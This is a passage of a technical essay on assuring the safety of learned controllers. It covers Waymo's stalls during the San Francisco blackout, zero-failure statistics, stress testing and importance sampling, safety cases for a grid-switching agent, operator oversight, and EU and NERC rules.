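Even a sound fallback may be unavailable when many controllers need it at once. This happened to Waymo's robotaxis during the San Francisco power failure of 20 December 2025, when their confirmation requests at dark traffic signals formed a backlog. Waymo doesn't describe these requests as a safety filter, but waiting for a remote worker's answer is a fallback for when the car's confidence is too low for it to act alone.

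In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that signals started to go dark around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as traffic congestion and other drivers' behaviour.

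SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve vehicles in at least 63 instances, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also reports that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power failure. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative had told the regulator in January that there were a "small number of instances" of this kind. SFCTA probably misread the number of stops when it stated that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, since that figure is almost twice the number of vehicles in the area.

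Each car's decision to stop and ask was reasonable on its own, but all the cars depended on the same team. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power failure raises demand to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. A proof that each car is safe if it gets an answer within a minute would still be correct, but it would no longer guarantee safety because answers would take longer than that.

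The individual checks also did not account for how stopped cars affect other traffic. Standing still at an intersection may look safe for one car, but it isn't safe if an ambulance is stuck behind it. Stanford CIS describes robotaxis blocking one another that day and suggests that clearing them could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each vehicle independently.

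Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. The fleet had since grown, so a test with a few cars and a few dark traffic lights would have missed the problem. Engineers would have had to simulate the entire fleet, the remote team and a large power failure together to find it.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff can now also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they make fewer requests. In the example above, an alert that led staff to stop the extra requests after five minutes would limit the backlog to 50 cars instead of 300. But if the mobile network failed, cars might lose contact with the people who help them just when they needed more help. They would then need a fallback that works without an answer, such as pulling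 over out of the way of traffic.

Grid controllers can rely on the same fallback. Suppose two neighbouring areas each plan to call on the same 30-megawatt generator if they lose a line. Each area's filter can correctly approve its own plan, but if a storm takes out a line in both areas, the generator can cover the shortfall in only one of them. The filters would have to check the two plans together and count the generator's output only once.

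## How much can testing show about rare events?

Engineers can't use a safety proof to estimate how likely events outside its model are. They could try to estimate this by running the controller for a long time and counting its failures. A good controller will often have none, so they need to know how much they can infer from a run without failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. If p were large, a clean run would be unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. By the usual convention, the upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

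$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who reported operating on more than 30 patients with no complications.

If a learned grid controller completes 100 simulated months without a blackout, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a blackout is about 3% a month. At that rate, the grid would have about a 30% chance of at least one blackout in a year.

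The same rule works for hours. Claiming fewer than one failure per 10,000 hours requires about 30,000 failure-free hours, or almost three and a half years. A team that stops after 10,000 failure-free hours can claim only that failures happen less than once in about 3,300 hours. If the controller fails once during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the original claim requires 47,400 hours.

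Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing.

The upper bound is the highest failure rate that fits the data reasonably well, and using it as a best estimate can lead to bad decisions. On the two-line grid with costs, running the local generator was worthwhile only if the chance of a line failure exceeded 0.3% an evening. After 100 evenings without a failure, the upper bound is 3%. An operator who treated 3% as the actual rate would pay for the generator every evening, even if records from similar lines pointed to 0.1%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using all such information and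 being "candid" rather than "conservative".

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism also compounds when someone combines several bounds. Suppose none of ten kinds of failure occurred in the 100 months. Adding the ten separate upper bounds gives 30% a month, but 100 months without any failure limit the combined rate to 3%.

### What a clean record assumes

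These figures require independent trials, the same conditions in the test as in service, and a controller that doesn't change.

Simulated months are often less independent than they look. If the 100 months reuse only ten sets of weather and demand data, and whether the controller fails depends entirely on those data, the test contains only ten independent trials and the bound is 26%. Similarly, a hundred robotaxis that each drive for 300 hours in the same city over the same two weeks log 30,000 hours in total, but they may not encounter a single large power failure.

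Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that reliability in one environment does not predict reliability in another. If a controller fails only in storms, and storms are five times as common in service as in the test, it will fail five times as often.

Retraining violates the third assumption. Littlewood and Strigini write that a repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and that the possible loss of reliability is "unbounded". They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards. Retraining a neural network can change all its weights at once, which makes the old record even less relevant. If an operator retrains a controller every month, no version runs for more than about 720 hours. Even with no failures, that supports only a claim of at most one failure per 240 hours.

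The safety record of earlier versions gives a little evidence about whether the next one is safe. If all n controllers produced by a training method were safe, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one is safe. After ten safe versions, the next still has about an 8% chance of being unsafe. This estimate also assumes that the new version is as similar to the old ones as they were to each other.

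In a simulator, the team can repeat the whole test after each retraining, but it has to keep count of its attempts, because if it retrains until a version passes, that version may have passed by luck. Suppose it trains 20 versions, each of which would black out the grid in 3% of months. Each has about a 5% chance of getting through a 100-month test without a blackout, so the chance that at least one does is over 60%.

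### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety requirements are far stricter than one failure per 10,000 hours. Two 1993 papers, Littlewood and Strigini's and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, make the classic argument that testing cannot establish such reliability.

Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would shorten this to 114 years.

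Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the most frequent faults appear first and each later repair removes less of the risk. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of running time, and 1,054 after 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

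Another way to avoid a long test is to combine two controllers. If a learned controller and its fallback each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they should fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that no feasible test can confirm this independence. If the two failed together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. On a grid, an evening when the learned controller fails is probably also difficult for its fallback.

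Faster computers have made it more practical to test for rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that very long simulated tests had become feasible. Grid controllers suit such tests because these controllers act only every five minutes. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion simulated hours without a failure, or 36 billion steps. At one millisecond per step, 1,000 processors could run them in ten hours. Butler and Finelli had already noted that testing could work for a slow system that runs much faster in a test, but they were concerned with systems such as flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

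The remaining doubt is about the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini note that, as statistical uncertainty shrinks, it matters more whether the test software is trustworthy and recognises failures correctly. Three billion failure-free hours in Grid2Op would be excellent evidence about how the controller performs there, but would provide no evidence about any dangerous mechanism that real grids have and Grid2Op lacks.

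### Making rare failures common in a test

Most simulated evenings are uneventful, so an ordinary test spends nearly all its time on cases that cause no trouble. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the test, then gives each result a smaller weight to correct for this. If a scenario ω has probability p(ω) in normal operation and q(ω) in the test, its weight is p(ω)/q(ω). The estimated risk is

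$$\hat{P}(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\,\frac{p(\omega_i)}{q(\omega_i)}$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a power line fails on one evening in 1,000, and the controller then fails to prevent a blackout one time in five. The true risk of a blackout is 0.02% an evening. The table compares an ordinary test with one in which a line fails on half the evenings.

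| | Ordinary test | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings simulated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evenings with a line failure | About 1 | About 500 |
| Blackouts | Probably none | About 100 |
| Weight of each blackout | 1 | 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 |
| Estimated risk per evening | Probably 0 | 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.02% |

The second estimate has a standard error of about a tenth of its value. An ordinary test would need about 550,000 evenings to match that precision.

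This precision applies only to blackouts that follow a line failure. Even if none of the test's roughly 500 quiet evenings has a blackout, by the rule of three the risk on a quiet evening could still be as high as 0.6%, which is 30 times the estimate in the table. The weights also depend on the assumed rate of line failures. If lines fail twice as often as assumed, the true risk is twice the estimate.

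Importance sampling works best when engineers already know which events to make more common. Adaptive stress testing can help find them. A search program, often trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the disturbances and looks for the most probable sequence that makes the controller fail:

$$\max_{w_1,\dots,w_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

Here $w_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, and the formula treats disturbances at different steps as independent. After each run, the program receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using improbable disturbances, then adjusts its next choices.

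Suppose the chance of losing two lines at once on a given evening is one in a million. The chance of losing one line is one in 1,000, and the chance that unusually high demand follows is one in 50, so the chance of that sequence is one in 50,000. If either scenario would cause a blackout, the search should favour the second because it is 20 times as likely. An opponent trained only to do damage would not take this difference into account.

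The search finds examples of failure but doesn't give an overall failure rate, because many other sequences may also cause a blackout. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the controller is safe either, since the program may have missed a failure. Engineers can use the examples to decide which disturbances to oversample, then estimate the risk by importance sampling.

Neither method can measure the risk from an event that the simulator cannot produce. The total risk has two parts:

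$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{\omega \in S} p(\omega)\,F(\omega) \;+\; \sum_{\omega \notin S} p(\omega)\,F(\omega)$$

S is the set of scenarios the simulator can produce, and F(ω) is the probability that the controller fails in scenario ω. Importance sampling estimates the first sum more efficiently, and adaptive stress testing searches S for the most probable failures. Neither method covers the second sum. For example, if a simulator doesn't model overvoltage protection, a search can run for a year without finding a cascade like the one in Iberia.

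An engineer who thinks of the missing mechanism can add it to the simulator, which moves those scenarios into the first sum. But the engineer has to get the scenarios' probability from another source, because simulating an event more often doesn't show how often it happens on a grid.

### Guarantees for learned controllers

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds this kind of statistical test into training. Its method trains a controller on a small set of scenarios, then tests it on new, randomly drawn ones. If the controller fails any of them, the method adds those scenarios to the training set, retrains the controller and tests it on fresh scenarios. A controller that passes is certified, with 99% confidence, to break its specification in at most 1% of scenarios. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, this requires 459 scenarios in a row without a failure, though the method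 used well over 1,000.

Curcio and colleagues certified controllers for a range of simulated robots, including a humanoid that had to run without falling. They also tested 25 ready-made reinforcement learning controllers for four of the robots, and only six passed the same safety check. Certification takes a lot of computation. Training and checking the humanoid's controller took almost 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, while ordinary methods without a certificate took 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card.

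This certificate is much more informative than an average score, but it is weaker than the paper's claim that the humanoid "never falls", because it allows a fall in up to 1% of scenarios. If each scenario were a month of grid operation, the same limit would allow a blackout about every eight years.

The loop also tests several controllers, but the proof considers only the final test. If ten bad controllers were tested, each with a 1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be almost 10%. Requiring higher confidence in each round would fix this. The certificate also covers only scenarios drawn from the simulator, and Curcio and colleagues leave transfer to real machines to future work. They did certify controllers with about 1% random noise in the sensors and motors, but this is a mild test of how the controllers would cope with errors in the simulator.

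Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, measure the difference between a simple model and a detailed simulator that includes randomness. For each state x and action u, they compute a bound γ such that

$$\left|\,E_w[\hat f(x,u,w)] - f(x,u)\,\right| \le \gamma(x,u)$$

Here f is the simple model, $\hat f$ is the simulator, w is the simulator's randomness and E is the average over it. To find γ, they run the simple model and the simulator from many sampled states, then add margins for sampling error and for the gaps between sampled states. In the robot example, they repeat each simulator run 1,000 times. They then design the controller to work for any average outcome within γ of the simple model's prediction.

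They tested this on a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller from their 2025 method, which ignored the simulator's randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, so by the rule of three its collision risk is below about 0.3% for that starting point in that simulator. The method's formal guarantee was 95.95% for the robot and 93.8% for a second example, a pendulum.

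Those percentages express confidence that the bound on the average behaviour is correct, and do not mean that 95.95% of runs are safe. A robot could follow a safe path on average while individual runs hit obstacles on either side. Sangeerth and colleagues say they want to extend the method to actual paths. Despite the title, they bound the gap between two computer models. They assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work.

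A grid operator could begin by simulating past steps from its own records, using the demand and failures that actually occurred, and comparing the results with the measurements. If 299 independent steps all had errors below 2 megawatts, the operator could be 95% confident that at most 1% of similar steps have errors of 2 megawatts or more. Consecutive steps are not independent, so the operator would have to choose steps from different days. The bound would apply only to conditions like those in the records, which on most grids include very few emergencies.

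### Estimating the chance of something new

Operators' records can also give a rough idea of how often new kinds of disturbance turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

where N is the number of recorded events and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Suppose an operator has recorded 500 disturbances, and 20 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next disturbance will be of a new kind is then about 20/500, or 4%.

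This works because each record can stand in for a new disturbance and be compared with the other 499. Exactly 20 records, or 4%, have no other of their kind among the rest, so they would have looked new. At 100 disturbances a year, the operator should expect about four new kinds in the coming year.

The estimate depends on how the operator sorts events into categories. If the exact time and weather are part of the description, all 500 events are different and the estimate is 100%. If the only categories are "line lost" and "generator lost", and both are common, the estimate is zero. For testing a controller, it makes sense to put two disturbances in the same category if the simulator can represent both with the same inputs and mechanisms.

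Clustered faults can make the estimate too low. If a storm causes a new kind of fault 15 times in one afternoon, that kind isn't counted among those seen only once, even though the operator has met it on only one occasion. Counting the storm as a single event would correct this. The records also leave out faults that nobody noticed, such as a wrong relay setting that has never mattered.

The estimate also depends on the future resembling the period in the records. A log from before the growth of large data centres would be a poor guide to how often 1,500 megawatts of demand will disappear at once. The 4% also does not measure how serious a new disturbance will be. Four new kinds a year might all be harmless, or one might black out the grid, and the counts alone are not enough to determine which is more likely.

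## What can a safety case for a learned controller claim?

An operator who expects about four new kinds of disturbance a year has no basis for claiming that a controller is safe against everything. Engineers can make a narrower claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. UL 4600 is a standard for writing safety cases for driverless cars. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US workshop organised by the computer scientist Rajeev Alur, lists it among existing safety standards.

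### A short safety case for a grid agent

Take a hypothetical agent on a grid of 186 lines. Every five minutes, it simulates a few hundred switching and redispatching actions and picks one. Its safety case could make this claim:

> After each action, the grid will stay within its voltage and current limits for the next 30 minutes, even if any one event on the failure list occurs, demand moves anywhere within the stated range, and the agent stops working.

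The claim applies only under stated conditions of use. In this example, at most two lines may be out for maintenance, the measurements must be less than a minute old, and a qualified operator must be on duty.

The failure list has 240 entries: 186 single lines, 40 generators and 14 pairs of circuits that share a tower. If a data centre is likely to drop its load after a fault, the entry for that fault also removes that load.

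The demand range lets each district draw up to 8% more or less than forecast. Raising demand everywhere by 8% would not find the worst case. Under the DC approximation, the highest flow on a line is

$$\text{forecast flow} + \sum_i |b_i|\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the largest forecast error allowed in district i, and $b_i$ is the change in the line's flow for each extra megawatt drawn there. Suppose four districts can each be off by 2 megawatts, and their effects on the line are 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.4. If demand rises in all four, the flow increases by only 0.6 megawatts. If it rises in the first two and falls in the others, the flow increases by 3.

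Voltages don't follow such a simple formula, so the checking program also runs a full power-flow calculation for each failure at low, expected and high demand. These 720 runs take less than a second in total, at one millisecond each. The low-demand runs matter because lightly loaded lines push voltages up.

The claim includes the agent's failure because a grid that meets only the weaker form of N-1 security may depend on the agent for corrective action. If it does, losing a line while the agent is down would leave the grid without that action. The operator must therefore either keep the grid secure without corrective action or arrange for another device or person to take it.

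Each assumption behind the claim needs its own evidence, a monitor that can detect when it no longer holds, and a planned response.

| Assumption | Evidence before use | Monitor | Response if it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's errors stay within its margin | Replays of past steps from 299 separate days | Compares each prediction with the next measurement | The agent stops switching and engineers look for the cause |
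| The list covers the failures that matter | Outage records, tower maps, checks of relay settings | Flags any trip or combination outside the list | The operator takes over, and engineers later add the event |
| Demand stays within the range | Forecast errors by district, season and weather | Compares actual demand with the range | The operator adds reserve and widens the range |
| Generators behave as modelled | Tests at each plant | Compares requested and delivered reactive power | The checker counts only what the plant delivers |
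| An operator can take over within 30 minutes | Timed drills | Tracks the operator's workload and the communication link | The agent proposes no new changes |
| The software is the version that passed the tests | Test log | Checks the version at every start | Engineers restore the tested version |

Even if all 299 replays fall within the margin, up to 1% of similar steps could plausibly fall outside it. The agent makes 105,120 decisions a year, so as many as 1,050 predictions a year could miss the margin. Comparing predictions with measurements after the agent goes into service will tighten this bound.

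### Why simulating every action is not enough

A developer might offer a much shorter argument: the agent simulated every action before taking it, so the system is safe. The first half can be true and the second false. If S is the set of acceptable grid states and $\hat w_t$ is the forecast for step t, the simulations have shown that

$$f(x_t, u_t, \hat w_t) \in S \quad \text{for every step } t$$

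The safety case needs

$$f(x_t, u_t, w) \in S \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ and every } w \in \mathcal{W}$$

where 𝒲 contains every combination of a listed failure and a demand within the range. It also needs evidence that the model is accurate enough and that the actual disturbance will usually be in 𝒲. A log of 105,120 successful simulations looks impressive, but if each one used the forecast and no failure, it is no evidence about how the grid copes with failures.

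Even the full safety case leaves some risk. Suppose the chance of a blackout in a year is 0.1% from listed failures that get past the checks and 1% from demand outside the range. If four unlisted disturbances also occur, each with a 2% chance of causing a blackout, they add about 8%, for a total of roughly 9%. Better simulation of the 240 listed failures could reduce that total by at most 0.1 percentage points. If each unlisted disturbance instead had a 0.2% chance of causing a blackout, the total would be below 2%. The overall risk therefore depends mostly on how likely unlisted disturbances are to cause a blackout, which the simulations can't estimate.

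*Science of Safe AI* says that testing and simulation provide no formal guarantees and may not resemble real use, while formal verification provides guarantees but is hard to apply to large systems. The workshop's participants also wanted control systems that can respond to threats nobody specified in advance. Such systems are a research goal, so an operator can't yet cite this ability as evidence.

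### Monitors and false alarms

Run-time monitoring is also limited, according to *Science of Safe AI*, because the correct answer is often unavailable while the system is running. On a grid, this affects some assumptions much more than others. If the agent predicts 61 megawatts on a line, it can check the meter five minutes later. It can't check its 240 failure predictions this way, because on almost every step none of those failures happens.

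A model can predict ordinary flows very well for years and still be wrong about the voltage after a trip. The best available evidence of its accuracy after trips comes from replaying every real one, including those that were harmless. Even when the grid recovers from a generator trip, engineers can compare the measured voltage with the voltage the agent had predicted for that failure.

False alarms also limit what monitors can do. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, the operator would get about three a day and might soon start ignoring them. With a chance of one in 100,000, there would be about one a year, but the monitor would be less sensitive. If the errors follow a bell curve, a prediction would have to be off by 4.4 standard deviations to trigger an alarm, compared with 2.6 at the 1% rate.

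After a real alarm, stopping the agent is safe only for a while. The 30-minute period in the claim gives an operator time to take over, but the operator may be unfamiliar with the layout the agent chose. The agent could keep an up-to-date list of the switching steps needed to return to a standard layout, each already simulated.

### Advising, acting after approval and acting alone

The safety case also depends on who makes the final decision. An agent that only advises shows its options and their simulated results, and the operator can choose something else. Bad advice can still cause harm, and so can missing advice if the operator relies on the agent's warnings.

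An agent that needs approval proposes one action and waits for the operator to accept or reject it. Suppose 1% of its proposals are unsafe, and the operator rejects 60% of those and 5% of the safe ones. The share of proposals that are unsafe and still go ahead falls from 1% to 0.4%, but only about one rejection in nine stops an unsafe action. An operator who usually finds that the agent was right may start approving everything, and then the approval step adds delay without adding safety.

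Research on supervision gives good reason to worry about this. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of a job leaves people with the hardest parts while taking away the practice they need to do them well. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 40 people worked on a flight simulation while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. Participants were much worse at noticing the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They noticed failures very well when monitoring was their only task.

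The participants were volunteers using a desktop simulation, so their exact performance may not carry over to a control room. An operator could measure how often its own staff catch unsafe proposals by planting some that the system would never carry out. If staff caught 70 out of 100, the true catch rate would probably be between about 60% and 80%, and the safety case could use that estimate instead of assuming that approval always works. Regular shifts without the agent would help staff keep their skills.

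If an agent acts without human approval, its safety case has to rest entirely on automatic checks, because it can't rely on anyone to catch its mistakes. There are still good reasons to allow this for some actions. Protection relays already disconnect lines without human approval because waiting for a person would damage equipment, and the Iberian cascade was far too fast for anyone to give meaningful approval.

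An operator can give the agent different levels of authority for different kinds of action. The agent might reconnect a line by itself after a check passes, ask for approval before splitting a substation, and only advise on disconnecting customers. The operator can then extend its authority gradually, based on its record with each kind of action.

### Do human operators foresee failures better?

Keeping a person in charge would help most if that person could foresee failures that the agent can't. But at six o'clock, neither the operator nor the agent knows which line lightning will hit at ten past. To foresee more than the agent, the operator would need better information or a better understanding of what it implies.

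Operators often have better information. A maintenance crew may have phoned about a damaged insulator, or a plant manager may have mentioned a sticking valve. An agent that received the same reports could act on them, as the controller in the earlier example could act on storm warnings.

Operators can also disconnect load. The agents in the competitions described earlier didn't have this option, because cutting off a load ended the episode. On the two-line grid with one line out, the remaining line can carry 80 of the 100 megawatts that customers want. An operator can disconnect 20 megawatts of load and keep the other 80 supplied, but an agent without that option may lose all 100, even if its model of the problem is perfect.

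The Iberian blackout is a warning against expecting too much. The operators had knowledge and powers that no benchmark agent has, but they didn't foresee how the separate problems would combine. The measures they used to damp the oscillations also helped to raise the voltage.

People may still be better at reasoning about a mechanism they have never seen. *Science of Safe AI* recommends using the judgement of pilots and operators who can override a system in exceptional conditions. A simulator trial could test how much that judgement adds. One group of operators would have their usual information and powers, and a second would have only the agent's measurements and actions. The difference between the two groups would show the value of the extra information and powers. Comparing the second group with the agent would show whether people also judge better when they have the same measurements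 and actions as the agent.

### What grid operators have deployed

Operators' own documents mostly describe the lowest level of authority. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning in real-time operations as decision support, which gives operators insights and recommendations to help them decide faster. It also covers applications in planning.

PJM was cautious a year earlier. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says AI has great potential that "will not be fully realized overnight", and lists five needs that a company must meet to deploy and sustain AI. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, had a working group on the subject from 2022 to 2024, which hoped AI could ease problems such as data overload and the growing mental load on operators.

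Some uses go beyond advice. RAND, a US research organisation, reports that grid operators have started to use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults, and predict supply and demand. Isolating a fault is a much narrower task than choosing the layout of a whole grid.

These operator documents date from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about what control rooms were running in late 2026. They do show that accepting a safety case for an agent acting alone would have required much more trust from operators than the advisory role ERCOT described.

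### When several operators use AI

A safety case for one agent can also fail because of what other agents do. The RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) models what happens as more operators on a grid adopt AI. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which manage demand for groups of customers, choose how much to use. Each has its own costs or benefits, and all share a penalty when supply and demand don't match.

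In each round, the program picks one operator at random. Unless a communication failure has cut that operator off, it chooses action a with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}}$$

Here u(a) is the operator's payoff if everyone else keeps doing what they did before. A higher T makes the best action more likely, but bad actions always have some chance of being chosen. In the main experiment, operators with AI could choose from every possible action, while those without it could choose only actions close to their current one. The team ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each level of adoption.

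With one or three AI-enabled operators of each type, total welfare rose close to the best value the team observed, around zero, with average final scores of about −15,000 and −16,000 respectively. With more adopters, the system improved faster at first, but more runs then fell towards a much worse equilibrium. In the team's version of the original model, where every operator had all the options, that equilibrium was about −4.5 million, and no run that reached it recovered.

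Tapia and colleagues attribute this to large mistakes. An operator with every option occasionally makes a very bad choice, such as a huge change in output. The next operator may be the wrong type to compensate, may be unable to change output enough, or may make another mistake. Operators with few options make only small mistakes, which others can usually correct.

RAND's article for general readers instead attributes the result to operators without AI struggling to make sense of the unexpected moves of those with it. But the model doesn't represent understanding or confusion, and according to the working paper, the operators without AI kept the system stable.

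The result is suggestive at best. It comes from one algorithm and a working paper that had no formal peer review, and the team couldn't fully reproduce the results of the model it started from. The model has no overloaded lines or cascades. The mistakes come from the random choice rule, so they are not evidence that real AI systems make more mistakes when they have more options.

In the working paper, Tapia and colleagues propose measures that include limiting the actions available to AI systems, adding human oversight and using AI in less critical parts of the grid. When they tested the first by letting AI-enabled operators choose only actions close to their current one, the system settled into a stable equilibrium at about −970,000. That is far better than −4.5 million but far worse than the −15,000 reached with a few unrestricted operators. They suggest that a somewhat wider but still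 limited set of actions might do better.

In the safety case, the equivalent condition would limit how large a change the agent may make in one step. The limit must still allow the changes needed in an emergency. In an earlier example, the local generator had to supply 20 megawatts within ten minutes of a line loss. A limit of 5 megawatts per five-minute step would allow only 10 megawatts in that time, and the line might trip.

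### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including those intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The earlier date applies to a grid agent that counts as a safety component.

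Whether an agent counts as a safety component is less clear. The amended law covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. It excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation where safety is not involved, although another provision qualifies this exclusion in certain cases of failure or malfunction. A switching agent that acts alone and whose mistakes could black out a city seems to meet the second part of the definition, even if its developer describes it as a way to save money.

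The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* suggest which advisory systems count as high-risk. Software that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but demand forecasting is not. A system that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk either, because it is one of several precautions and a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage.

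That reasoning leaves out missed warnings, which matter if staff have stopped looking for the problem themselves. In another example, the European Commission accepts that a malfunction in a system that forecasts grid imbalances can affect grid stability, but doesn't classify the system as high-risk because it finds no direct link to harm. This is hard to reconcile with the anomaly detector that is in scope. The examples accompany draft guidelines, and the Commission notes that they aren't exhaustive and may change. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category "a narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

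If the agent is high-risk, its provider must manage "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, make the system resilient to faults in its environment, design it so that people can oversee and stop it, and monitor it once it is in use. The risk-management duty covers every entry on the failure list and probably some unlisted combinations. How far that duty extends depends on what counts as foreseeable, which people dispute in the case of the Iberian blackout.

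If a system was already in service before the new date, the duties generally apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An operator who retrains an agent every month would need to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

### Which rules cover unlisted contingencies?

In North America, NERC's guidance on AI in real-time operations is advisory. Its mandatory standards apply to the companies that run the grid, whatever software they use, and require certified people in the control room, so an agent can't simply replace the operator. The planning standard also goes beyond single losses and requires companies to study extreme events, such as losing every line along a shared route, but these events still come from a list.

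Such lists tend to grow after something has gone wrong. NERC, for example, did not ask planners to identify contingencies in which many data centres disconnect together until this had happened on real grids. Later operators can simulate such an event, but the first operator to face it did not have it on the list.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with unknown events most directly. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a sensor misreads an unusual scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe. They must also search for unknown hazardous ones and argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

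| Rule | Does it apply to a grid agent? | How it treats unlisted contingencies |
|---|---|---|
| EU system operation guideline | Yes, through the grid operator | Doesn't require operators to list out-of-range contingencies |
| EU AI Act | If the agent is a safety component, from December 2027 | Covers them as far as they are reasonably foreseeable |
| NERC's mandatory standards | Yes, through the grid operator | Add named extreme events to the list |
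| ISO 21448 | No, but an operator could borrow the method | Requires a search for unknown hazards and an argument about the remaining risk |

A grid operator could borrow the method by running adaptive stress tests before deployment and recording every surprise afterwards. Suppose the safety case assumes four new kinds of disturbance a year and the agent meets nine in its first six months. If the assumption were right, the chance of a count that high would be less than one in 1,000. The operator should then reduce the agent to an advisory role until engineers understand the new events, even if none of them has caused a blackout.
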